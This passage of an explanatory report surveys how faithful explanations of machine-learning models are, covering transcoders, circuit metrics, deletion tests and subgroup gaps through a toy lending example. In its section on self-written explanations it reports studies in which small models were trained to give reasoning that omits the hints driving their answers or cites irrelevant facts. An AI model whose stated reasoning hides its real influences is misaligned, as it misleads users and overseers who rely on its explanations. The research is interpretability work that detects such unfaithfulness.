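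On tabular data, how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up depends on the problem. Mumuni and Mumuni present a chart in which accuracy falls as models become easier to interpret. The chart illustrates a general tendency on complex problems, and they add that simple models are competitive on simpler ones. Sokol and Flach consider it a mistake to treat accuracy and explainability as inherently incompatible. A lender can test this on its own records by training an interpretable model and an opaque one, then comparing their accuracy on cases that neither has seen.

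A simple model of raw image pixels would be both inaccurate and hard to read, so the relevant loss of accuracy is the one caused by the concept bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues cite concept embedding models, which relax the bottleneck to recover accuracy. This implies that the strict version had lost some. Relaxing the bottleneck can also allow more leakage.

Madsen and colleagues review research showing that many models with quite different internal workings can be equally accurate on the same data. The more such models there are, the better the chance that one is easy to read. But an exact explanation is correct only about the model it describes, and may not hold for another that is equally accurate. On the sample of six applicants, the one-question tree and the lender's formula are both readable and perfectly accurate. An explanation based on the tree would give applicant 1111 income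 as the reason, while one based on the formula would also cite a clean history.

### Whether to replace opaque models

Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises her objection: post-hoc methods only approximate a model's behaviour and give no direct access to its mechanism. Her argument is persuasive in lending, because refused applicants can't check an approximation, and a lender gives up very little by using a readable model if it predicts repayment about as well.

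Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object to the idea that such models serve as their own explanations. They point out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and that reading reasons off a tree or a list produces the redundancy described above. But they also give a reason to use these models, since a program can compute rigorous explanations for them quickly, so their position is compatible with Rudin's recommendation. An auditor can read the tree to learn how the lender decides in general, but applicant 0101 needs a program to remove the irrelevant income and show what secured this particular loan.

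Oh defends post-hoc methods in science, where researchers often care less about the model than about the phenomenon behind its training data. A biologist may train a model on patient data to learn about a disease. A post-hoc explanation that is only roughly true of the model can still suggest a hypothesis about the disease that an experiment can then test. Oh compares this with the deliberate simplifications used elsewhere in science, and argues that such explanations can produce real understanding if researchers state their limits and test them against evidence. The justification comes from the reliability of the whole process, so nobody needs to follow the model's internal steps.

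This answers Rudin's objection only if someone runs the experiment. It also doesn't catch omissions, since nobody will test a factor that the explanation left out. And it assumes the model approximates the phenomenon well. If the model has picked up a quirk of one hospital's records, even a perfect explanation of the model will mislead the biologist.

Rudin and Oh disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Rudin's recommendation is about decisions that affect people and Oh's defence is about forming hypotheses. They conflict when someone acts on an untested scientific explanation, for example by changing a treatment. Oh also limits the defence to models that researchers can examine freely, and excludes proprietary systems, such as a bank's secret credit model, and generative models, such as chatbots.

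## Explaining large language models after training

Few companies build language models the way Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, so explanations usually have to come after training. Researchers can fit a more readable substitute for parts of the network, look for a small sub-network that performs a given task, or ask the model to explain itself. The first two approaches address the model's inner workings, so for them a sound explanation accurately describes how the model computes its output, and a complete one covers all of that computation.

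### Replacement models and error terms

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position with a large set of artificial neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret.

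A sparse autoencoder rewrites the numbers at one point in the network as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary, with only a few patterns active at a time. A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. Researchers call these patterns features, but "internal features" is clearer here because the lender's features are facts about applicants. Researchers name an internal feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

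For one layer, the result is

*y* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

where *y* is the MLP's actual output, each *a* is the strength of an internal feature, and each *d* is the fixed pattern that the feature adds. The error *e* is whatever the sum has missed.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Anthropic called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each internal feature can contribute to the output of every later MLP. Replacing the MLPs with this transcoder and leaving out the errors produces an ordinary surrogate. For an 18-layer research model, the surrogate's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million internal features still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

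To study a single prompt, the researchers add the errors back and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, but only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). As with the remainder in Steerling, the match is not evidence that the named parts are any good.

An attribution graph represents a language model's computation on a prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the errors and the output, and its connections show how much each node contributes to the next. An error node affects other nodes but has no name and no inputs of its own, so nobody can trace it back to the prompt.

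### Sixty units explained and forty not

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph in two ways. Both scores use the absolute values of the contributions to each node, scaled to add up to 1.

- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt through internal features, without starting at an error node.
- The **completeness score** is calculated node by node. It takes the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. "Graph completeness" is a safer name for it, because it gives credit for partly explained routes.

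Suppose a language model makes the lender's decisions and refuses an applicant. The graph has one internal feature, which researchers named "poor credit history". Of 100 units of influence on the refusal, 80 come from this feature and 20 from an error node. The feature gets three quarters of its input from the words of the application and one quarter from another error node. So 60 units run from the application through the named feature to the refusal, and 40 start at error nodes.

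The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Graph completeness is higher:

(1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.80) = 0.78

If the feature's name is accurate, the 60 units show a route by which the application's wording led to the refusal. The 40 unexplained units might reflect the missing guarantor, the applicant's postcode or anything else, and they could have made the difference between approval and refusal. A score of 0.60 does not mean that the explanation is 60% true, or that the model would refuse 60% of such applicants without the errors.

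For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score fell much further because it counts only unbroken routes, and errors can enter at every step. If a tenth of the input at each step is error, a route of five steps keeps only 59% of its influence. Cross-layer transcoders tend to give shorter routes.

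A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For another prompt, graph completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A short explanation of a language model is therefore less complete, as is a short rule for the lender.

Progress since then has been modest. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on an open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. The best scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for graph completeness. The second best on both scores, at 0.589 and 0.897, was the least accurate of the four at reconstructing the MLPs. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its high scores to its larger number of active internal features, 452 per token against 360 for the best one. Anyone comparing two scores therefore needs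 to know how many internal features each explanation used. For example, a graph that includes every original neuron has a replacement score of 1 without explaining anything.

Neither score measures what the method leaves out by design. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model output "B" because an internal feature marked B as correct. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

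### Whether the model computes the same way

A graph without errors could still describe a different route to the output from the one the model takes. To test soundness, researchers change an internal feature in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

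This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, but it doesn't show that the graph contains the whole mechanism. The researchers often had to push internal features well beyond their normal strength to change an answer. In broader tests, a change had similar effects in the replacement model and the original one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability research, reports that other groups have since rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the findings.

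Training can favour an unsound explanation. Suppose a network applies the lender's rule in two steps, first working out "high income or guarantor" and then combining the result with credit history. A cross-layer transcoder could instead learn internal features that recognize each kind of successful application and write the approval directly into the last layer. It would get all sixteen decisions right but hide the intermediate step. Training favours this shortcut because an early internal feature can write to later layers with little extra penalty, whereas a separate feature for the second step would use up part of the limit on active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this fault on a small logical network whose true steps were known. The true steps of a large language model are unknown, so it is hard to say how common the fault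 is there.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that many internal features in 13 published transcoders were near copies of single neurons. In one dictionary of about 32,000 features, some 8,100 matched a neuron, and 94% of those reappeared when the transcoder was retrained from a different random start. Only about 2,200 of the remaining 24,000 or so reappeared. The features that did not match a neuron also agreed less well with the MLP's response to small changes in its input.

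Those other internal features can still be meaningful. For most of the two-word phrases tested, the transcoder had a feature that responded to exactly that phrase, while single neurons almost never did. Naming such a feature after its phrase would correctly describe when it is active, but the model itself may not use any such unit in its calculation.

### Circuits and what counts as removing the rest

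A circuit is a sub-network that researchers believe performs a particular task. It consists of the model's own parts, so no surrogate introduces errors, but the researchers may have picked the wrong parts or too few. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", and Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads (units within the attention layers) that are mainly responsible for this behavior.

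A 2022 paper proposed three tests for the claim that a circuit, a subset of a model's parts, explains how the model performs a task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* reviews these tests. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. It is complete if removing any group of its parts has much the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. It is minimal if every part contributes. The minimality test is necessary because the whole model passes the other two.

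Later papers often use simpler versions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calculates

faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

where *m* is average performance on the task, *C* is the circuit alone, *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything disabled. A perfect circuit scores 1. Circuit completeness is about what happens when the circuit itself is disabled, and there a perfect score is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps.

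The simpler completeness test can miss a backup. Applicants 1101 and 1111 have a clean history, a high income and a guarantor. A circuit containing only history and income approves both, so it is faithful. With history and income disabled, the rest of the lender approves neither, so the circuit also scores a perfect 0 on the simpler test. The original test exposes the omission because, with income alone disabled, the circuit refuses both applicants while the full lender still approves them on the strength of the guarantor. Language models also have such backups, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats them as "or" connections that a search for circuits has to recover.

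All these tests require disabling part of a network, which researchers call ablation. A disabled part still has to pass on some value, and the choice affects the score. The same two-part circuit gives different results on the lender's six approvals, depending on what stands in for the guarantor:

| Value used in place of the guarantor | Approvals reproduced |
|---|---|
| always "no guarantor" | 4 of 6 |
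| the value from a randomly chosen applicant | 5 of 6 on average |
| always "guarantor" | 6 of 6 |

To ablate (disable) part of a language model, researchers usually replace its activation with zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a different prompt (resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since nothing makes it a neutral value for the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to disable whole components or only the connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

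The choice between averages, resampling and zeros can change both the verdict on a circuit and how circuits rank. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the 26 heads from GPT-2 small and got a faithfulness of 0.956 with averages but 0.644 with resampling. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same search method and checked them on new prompts. In one set of comparisons, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness 8.4% of the time with resampling and 51.9% of the time with zeros.

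A high score can also hide what a circuit omits. Zhang and colleagues separated the prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly from those it got wrong. With averages as the replacement values, several circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the first group but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the second. Where the model made a mistake, the circuit usually gave the right name instead. This barely affects an average over all prompts, because the model made only 225 mistakes in one test of 26,000 prompts. But these circuits omit what a developer would need to find out why the model fails. In this case, the researchers could recover the missing parts by adding attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, which raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

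### Explanations that the model writes itself

A language model can also explain its answer in words, either by reasoning before it answers or by giving a reason afterwards. The explanation may be false, or it may be true but incomplete. Suppose a language model that follows the lender's rule refuses applicant 0110, who has only a clean history and a home. The explanation "We refused you because you own a home" would be false, while "We refused you because your income is low" would be true but leave out the guarantor. Changing the home to a rented one shows that the first explanation is false, because the model still refuses the applicant. The omission in the second can be found only by testing a change that the explanation doesn't mention.

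Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small model to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing made-up reasoning. It got 98% right with hints and 38% without, but its reasoning never mentioned the hints. The gap proves that the reasoning left out a major influence on the answers. It is harder to establish whether the rest of a given piece of reasoning is false, since the model could have answered some of the questions without a hint.

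Completeness is becoming a bigger problem for written reasoning in general, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much a written reason helps, and how much access to the model's internals adds when the reason is false or missing. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed a randomly chosen decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to give true reasons, a third learned to cite facts that played no part in the decision, and a third had no training in giving reasons.

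A second AI model then received ten of a copy's decisions, usually with one other source of information, and wrote a rule. A third model applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the copy's decisions.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's written reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
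| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

True reasons added 8.8 percentage points, more than any internal tool. False reasons subtracted 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Their effect may have been small because the ten real decisions contradicted them. But the rules written from false reasons named the irrelevant facts more often than expected by chance.

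The true reasons were also incomplete. The researchers collected only about ten tokens of each, and a reason for one decision may not cover the other branches of the tree. This probably explains part of the gap between 81.8% and a perfect score.

Internal access helped when the tool measured which facts affected the decision. Relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution, added 4.7 points for copies without trained reasons and 3.7 for those with false ones. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing added almost nothing. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores the tools gave individual facts in the car-buying task. Whether a copy's rule used a fact accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 0.1% for the autoencoder method in the table. An internal feature can be active and correctly named "price" even when the price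 doesn't affect the model's decision.

The comparison may slightly understate what these two tools can do, because they used ready-made dictionaries created before the researchers trained the rules into the copies. Dictionaries fitted to each copy might have done better. In other respects the test was easy, with small models, ten labelled facts and simple rules. Even so, when a rule used four facts and the copy had no trained reasons, no method predicted more than 61% of the decisions. The researchers also had an AI agent try to improve the results by combining tools. After 78 attempts over about 25 hours, its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

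## Measuring and reporting the fidelity of an explanation

The Pando researchers scored explanations by having another model use them to predict new decisions. The same method works for any explanation that implies predictions. It is best to state what the explanation claims and choose the test cases before picking a metric, because an evaluator who starts with the metric may test a claim that nobody made. The next steps are to score soundness and completeness, repeat the scoring for subgroups and repeated runs, and publish the limits.

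### The claim and the test cases

Suppose the lender tells applicant 1111, "Your credit history was the main reason we approved you." This could mean several things:

- The applicant would have lost the loan with a poor history. This is true, because the lender refuses 1011.
- The clean history would have been enough without the other three facts. This is false, because the lender refuses 0100.
- The clean history moved the outcome further from the average than any other fact did. This is true, since its Shapley value is 0.458 and the next highest is 0.083.

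Each meaning needs its own test. Shanklin and colleagues divide any such test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so evaluators have to justify them by how the explanation will be used. When they examined the American bank's method of choosing reasons for refusal, they found that the legal setting supported some of its choices and left others unresolved.

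The choice of test cases can change the result even when the model and the explanation stay the same. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give the example of an animal-recognition program, for which an explanation that ignores marsupials may be good enough in North America but not in Australia. The test cases should therefore resemble those that readers will apply the explanation to, and the explainer must not have used them already. Otherwise, the score may be as misleading as the one-question tree's perfect score on the six applicants used to build it.

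A perfect score is stronger evidence when it comes from more cases. If a rule has no exceptions in *n* randomly drawn cases, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that bound is about 1%, and it applies only to the population the cases were drawn from.

### Scoring soundness

If *f*(*x*) is the model's output and *g*(*x*) is the output that the explanation predicts, two basic measures over *N* cases are

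label agreement = (number of cases where *g*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*)) / *N*

score error = Σ |*g*(*xᵢ*) − *f*(*xᵢ*)| / *N*

Label agreement means little without a comparison. The one-question tree agrees with the lender on ten of sixteen applicants, but so does the statement "everyone is refused", because the lender refuses ten. Splitting the figure by prediction helps. The tree agrees with the lender on six of the eight applicants it predicts will be refused, but on only four of the eight it predicts will be approved.

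Score error matters when people use the score itself, for example to set an interest rate. The weighted sum fitted to the lender earlier can get every decision right with a suitable cutoff, but its scores are off by 0.19 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen approved case scores higher than a randomly chosen refused one. The weighted sum has a perfect AUROC of 1 because it scores every approved applicant above every refused one, but AUROC doesn't measure how accurate those scores are.

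Rank correlation also compares orders. If there are no ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of items and *dᵢ* is the difference between item *i*'s two ranks. Sokol and Flach suggest using it to compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies it to attributions, comparing the size of each attribution with the change in output when that feature alone changes. For applicant 1111, the exact Shapley values score 0.82 on this test, with tied features sharing a rank. They contain no error, but they rank income and the guarantor above home ownership, whereas changing any one of the three alone makes no difference. The score falls short of 1 because the test and the attributions concern different questions.

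Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures for explanations given to many people. For a case *x* and a randomly drawn case *x′*,

consistency(*x*) = Pr[ *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that *x′* receives the same explanation ]

sufficiency(*x*) = Pr[ *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that the explanation of *x* is true of *x′* ]

Averaging over all cases gives a score for the whole explainer. Suppose the lender gives every applicant one of four reasons:

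| Reason given | Applicants who receive it | Same decision among them | Applicants it is true of | Same decision among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor history | 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| High income | 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Has a guarantor | 2 | 2 of 2 | 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Low income and no guarantor | 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 | 4 of 4 |

Consistency is 1, since people who receive the same reason always get the same decision. Sufficiency is 13/16, or 0.81. Half of the people with a high income are refused, so an approved applicant who tells a friend that the reason was "high income" may mislead the friend. For rules, sufficiency equals average precision.

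Some explainers get a perfect consistency score by construction. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP does, because two cases with the same attributions and the same baseline must have the same output. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the attributions describe the model well. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that nobody can verify consistency from samples unless the explainer reuses its explanations, because the test compares cases that share an explanation.

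### Scoring completeness

Sokol and Flach measure completeness by support, the share of cases to which an explanation applies. Support should be reported with soundness, because a false explanation that applies to every case still has full support. A more informative report would give the number of decisions a reader could predict correctly from the explanation, the number they would get wrong, and the number the explanation doesn't cover.

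| Explanation of the lender | Right | Wrong | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves people with a high income, refuses the rest | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Approves people with a clean history, refuses the rest | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Approves people with a clean history and a high income | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| The full formula | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Explanations in other forms need different checks. Singh and colleagues define at least one metric of soundness and one of success (having an explanation for every input) for each of three forms: feature importance, counterfactuals and rules.

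For counterfactuals, the usual check on soundness is validity, the share of suggested changes that really alter the prediction. An online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists a dozen studies that use it. The lender example shows what simple checks of each form can reveal:

| Form and example | Soundness check | Result | Inputs with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
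| Counterfactual: "a high income would get you approved", from the one-question tree | Does the change reverse the refusal? | 2 of 6 | 6 of 10 refused applicants |
| Rule: "a clean history and a high income mean approval" | Does everyone who fits the rule get approved? | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 approved applicants |
| Feature importance: exact Shapley values | Do larger values go with larger effects? | *ρ* = 0.82 for applicant 1111 | all 16 applicants |

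The counterfactual explainer fails in both respects. Its advice works for only two of the six people who receive it, and it gives none to the four refused applicants who already have a high income. The last row shows the limits of success as a measure, since SHAP gives everyone an explanation even though its attributions are not complete.

### Deletion tests

Feature attributions rarely imply predictions about other people, so researchers usually test them by altering the input. If the highlighted features matter, removing them should change the output. Three common scores are

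infidelity = E[ (*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])² ]

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

keep-only score = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Here *s* is the model's score for the output being explained, *I* is a randomly chosen alteration, *φ*·*I* is the change in score that the attributions predict for that alteration, and *R* is the set of highlighted features. A good explanation has low infidelity, high comprehensiveness and a low keep-only score. Researchers normally call the keep-only score "sufficiency", but it differs from the measure Dasgupta and colleagues define under that name.

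Any two of these scores can produce the opposite rankings that Shanklin and colleagues proved possible, as in the lender example. For applicant 1111, attribution A assigns 1 to history, 0.1 to home ownership and 0 to everything else. Attribution B uses the exact Shapley values. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

| Test | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, deleting one feature at a time | 0.0025 | 0.077 | A |
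| Squared error when income and guarantor are deleted together | 1 | 0.69 | B |
| Keep-only score for the top two features | 1 | 0 | B |

Attribution A wins the first test even though it credits home ownership, which the lender ignores. When only one feature of 1111 changes, the lender's decision depends only on history. Anyone who wanted A to look better could choose that test and report the result truthfully.

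With images, researchers often delete pixels in order of importance and plot the fall in the model's probability. They can also start from a blank image and insert the pixels in the same order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and uses two kinds of replacement pixel because the choice might affect the scores. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, adds that results can depend on how the test divides the image into regions and on the order of deletion. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, report that scores on tabular data also often change with the test's settings, so they may reflect the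 test more than the explanation.

Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Black patches on a photograph may change a model's prediction whatever they cover, and that change then raises or lowers the explanation's score. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to measure the effect with explanations they took to be perfect. They trained decision trees on images of simple shapes, then explained each prediction by marking the pixels the tree had tested to reach it. One set of 52,000 images had black backgrounds, where a black patch often changes little, and the other had textured backgrounds, where it stands out. The table gives average scores on 2,000 images from each set.

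| Metric | Score expected for a perfect explanation | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these metrics are too unreliable for real use. The imperfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the explanations themselves may not have been perfect. A tree's path can contain irrelevant conditions, and the researchers weighted each pixel by how well it had sorted the training examples, not by its effect on the output. The drop from one background to the other is stronger evidence, because both correlation measures fell sharply even though the same procedure produced the explanations. Region perturbation hardly changed.

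*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews attempts to repair deletion tests. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the highlighted content removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retrained model may rely on different information from the original. If everyone with a clean credit history in a lender's records owned a home and nobody else did, a model retrained without credit history could use home ownership instead and lose no accuracy. The test would then wrongly suggest that the original model ignores credit history. ROAD fills the gap instead of retraining, because its developers found that the shape of a deleted area can itself reveal the right answer. For tabular data, a modest precaution is to take replacement values from real records and discard impossible combinations.

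*Position*, a paper calling for formal definitions of correctness, criticizes popular faithfulness metrics for rewarding explainers that credit features unrelated to what the model is meant to predict. This is a serious fault when a scientist wants to learn about the world, but it need not be one when an auditor wants to learn about the model. The model may use such a feature, and a sound explanation then has to include it.

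### Groups that the average hides

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, 50 of them under 25. Of those 50, 40 have a low income, a clean history and a guarantor, and no other applicant fits that description. The explanation "we approve only people with a high income and a clean history" is right about 960 applicants, or 96%. Among applicants under 25, it is right about 10 of the 50, or 20%.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four standard datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on half of each dataset and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates, a small decision tree and an additive model. They then measured fidelity on held-out cases in two ways:

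gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-explained group

gap between groups = average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

The table shows the gaps in label agreement, in percentage points, for the neural networks.

| Prediction | Cases | Groups | LIME, from average | LIME, between groups | Tree, from average | Tree, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 48,842 | sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
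| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | race (5 groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | race (2 groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The gaps were large on two datasets and small on the other two, so a developer can't assume that a gap will be large or small. With logistic regression, LIME's gaps never exceeded 2.4 points. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that the worst-explained group isn't always a minority. Judging from the two LIME figures for the income data, the worse-explained sex made up about two thirds of the cases.

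SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, but its attributions always add up to the model's output, so comparing the two totals cannot reveal an error. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as designers often do to keep explanations short. LIME's gaps also grew with fewer features.

These errors can mislead an auditor about discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the difference in approval rates between two groups by the difference between the groups' average signed errors. In the example above, the explanation understates approvals among the young by 80 percentage points and is right about everyone else. An auditor who relied on it would think the lender treated young people far worse than it does. If the errors ran in the other direction, the auditor could miss real discrimination.

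Giving more weight to misclassified cases during training reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network, but balancing the groups before fitting the tree mostly did not help. Designers therefore still need to measure the gaps and report how many cases each one is based on. The 20% figure, for example, is based on only 50 young applicants, so its margin of error is about 11 points.

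Other studies suggest comparing more than accuracy. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research on healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. For text, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", so only those words can account for a gap.

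### Repeated runs and rival explainers

Sokol and Flach call an explainer stable if it gives the same explanation each time it receives the same input. Anyone can check this by running the explainer repeatedly on the same input and recording how often the main reasons change, as Patel did with LIME. Stability is necessary for a sound refusal letter but doesn't establish soundness, because an explainer can give the same false reason every time.

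They also want similar cases to get similar explanations, and explanations of one case to be comparable across models trained on the same data. Both wishes can conflict with soundness. Applicants 0100 and 0101 differ in one fact and get opposite decisions, so their explanations should differ. If a retrained model's decisions no longer depend on guarantors, a sound explanation has to reflect that change.

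Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such differences can come from the methods' assumptions as well as from errors, so the survey proposes a ten-item checklist for disclosing the assumptions behind published attributions.

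### A specimen report

Sokol and Flach's fact sheets offer a broader form of disclosure. A sheet has 36 entries under five headings: what the explainer can be applied to, how people operate it, how usable its explanations are, what risks it creates, and how its developers have tested it. They designed it for a whole method, such as LIME, and recommend stating whether each entry describes the theory or the software, since programs can lose properties that the theory guarantees. The same entries can be cut down to fit a single explanation. Here is a short sheet for a one-sentence summary of the lender:

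| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The lender approves applicants with a clean credit history and refuses everyone else." This describes decisions, not how the program reaches them. |
| Intended use | An overview for new staff. Not for refusal letters or advice to applicants. |
| Population tested | All 16 combinations of the four recorded facts, counted equally. Real applicants may be distributed differently. |
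| Soundness | Agrees with the lender on 14 of 16. Predicted refusals: 8 of 8 right. Predicted approvals: 6 of 8 right. Calling everyone refused would get 10 of 16. |
| Completeness | Gives a prediction for all 16, but omits the effects of income and guarantors. |
| Subgroups | With a guarantor, 8 of 8 right; without, 6 of 8. High income, 8 of 8; low income, 6 of 8. Homeowners and others, 7 of 8 each. |
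| Known exceptions | 0100 and 0110. Both have a clean history but are refused because they have neither a high income nor a guarantor. |
| Stability | The sentence is fixed, so it does not vary between runs. Retest after any change to the model. |

The entry on population matters because the error rate depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If 30% of real applicants have a clean history, a low income and no guarantor, the sentence is wrong about 30% of all applicants, not two in sixteen. The lender can calculate the real figure from its own records without querying the model again.

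A full list of exceptions can also reveal more of the model than its owner wants to disclose. Sokol and Flach list this risk and suggest giving less exact thresholds, or a direction of change such as "slightly more". Following this advice, the lender could write that "some applicants with a clean history are refused for other reasons". This is vaguer than naming 0100 and 0110, but it is true, and it warns new staff not to promise anyone a loan based on a clean history alone.
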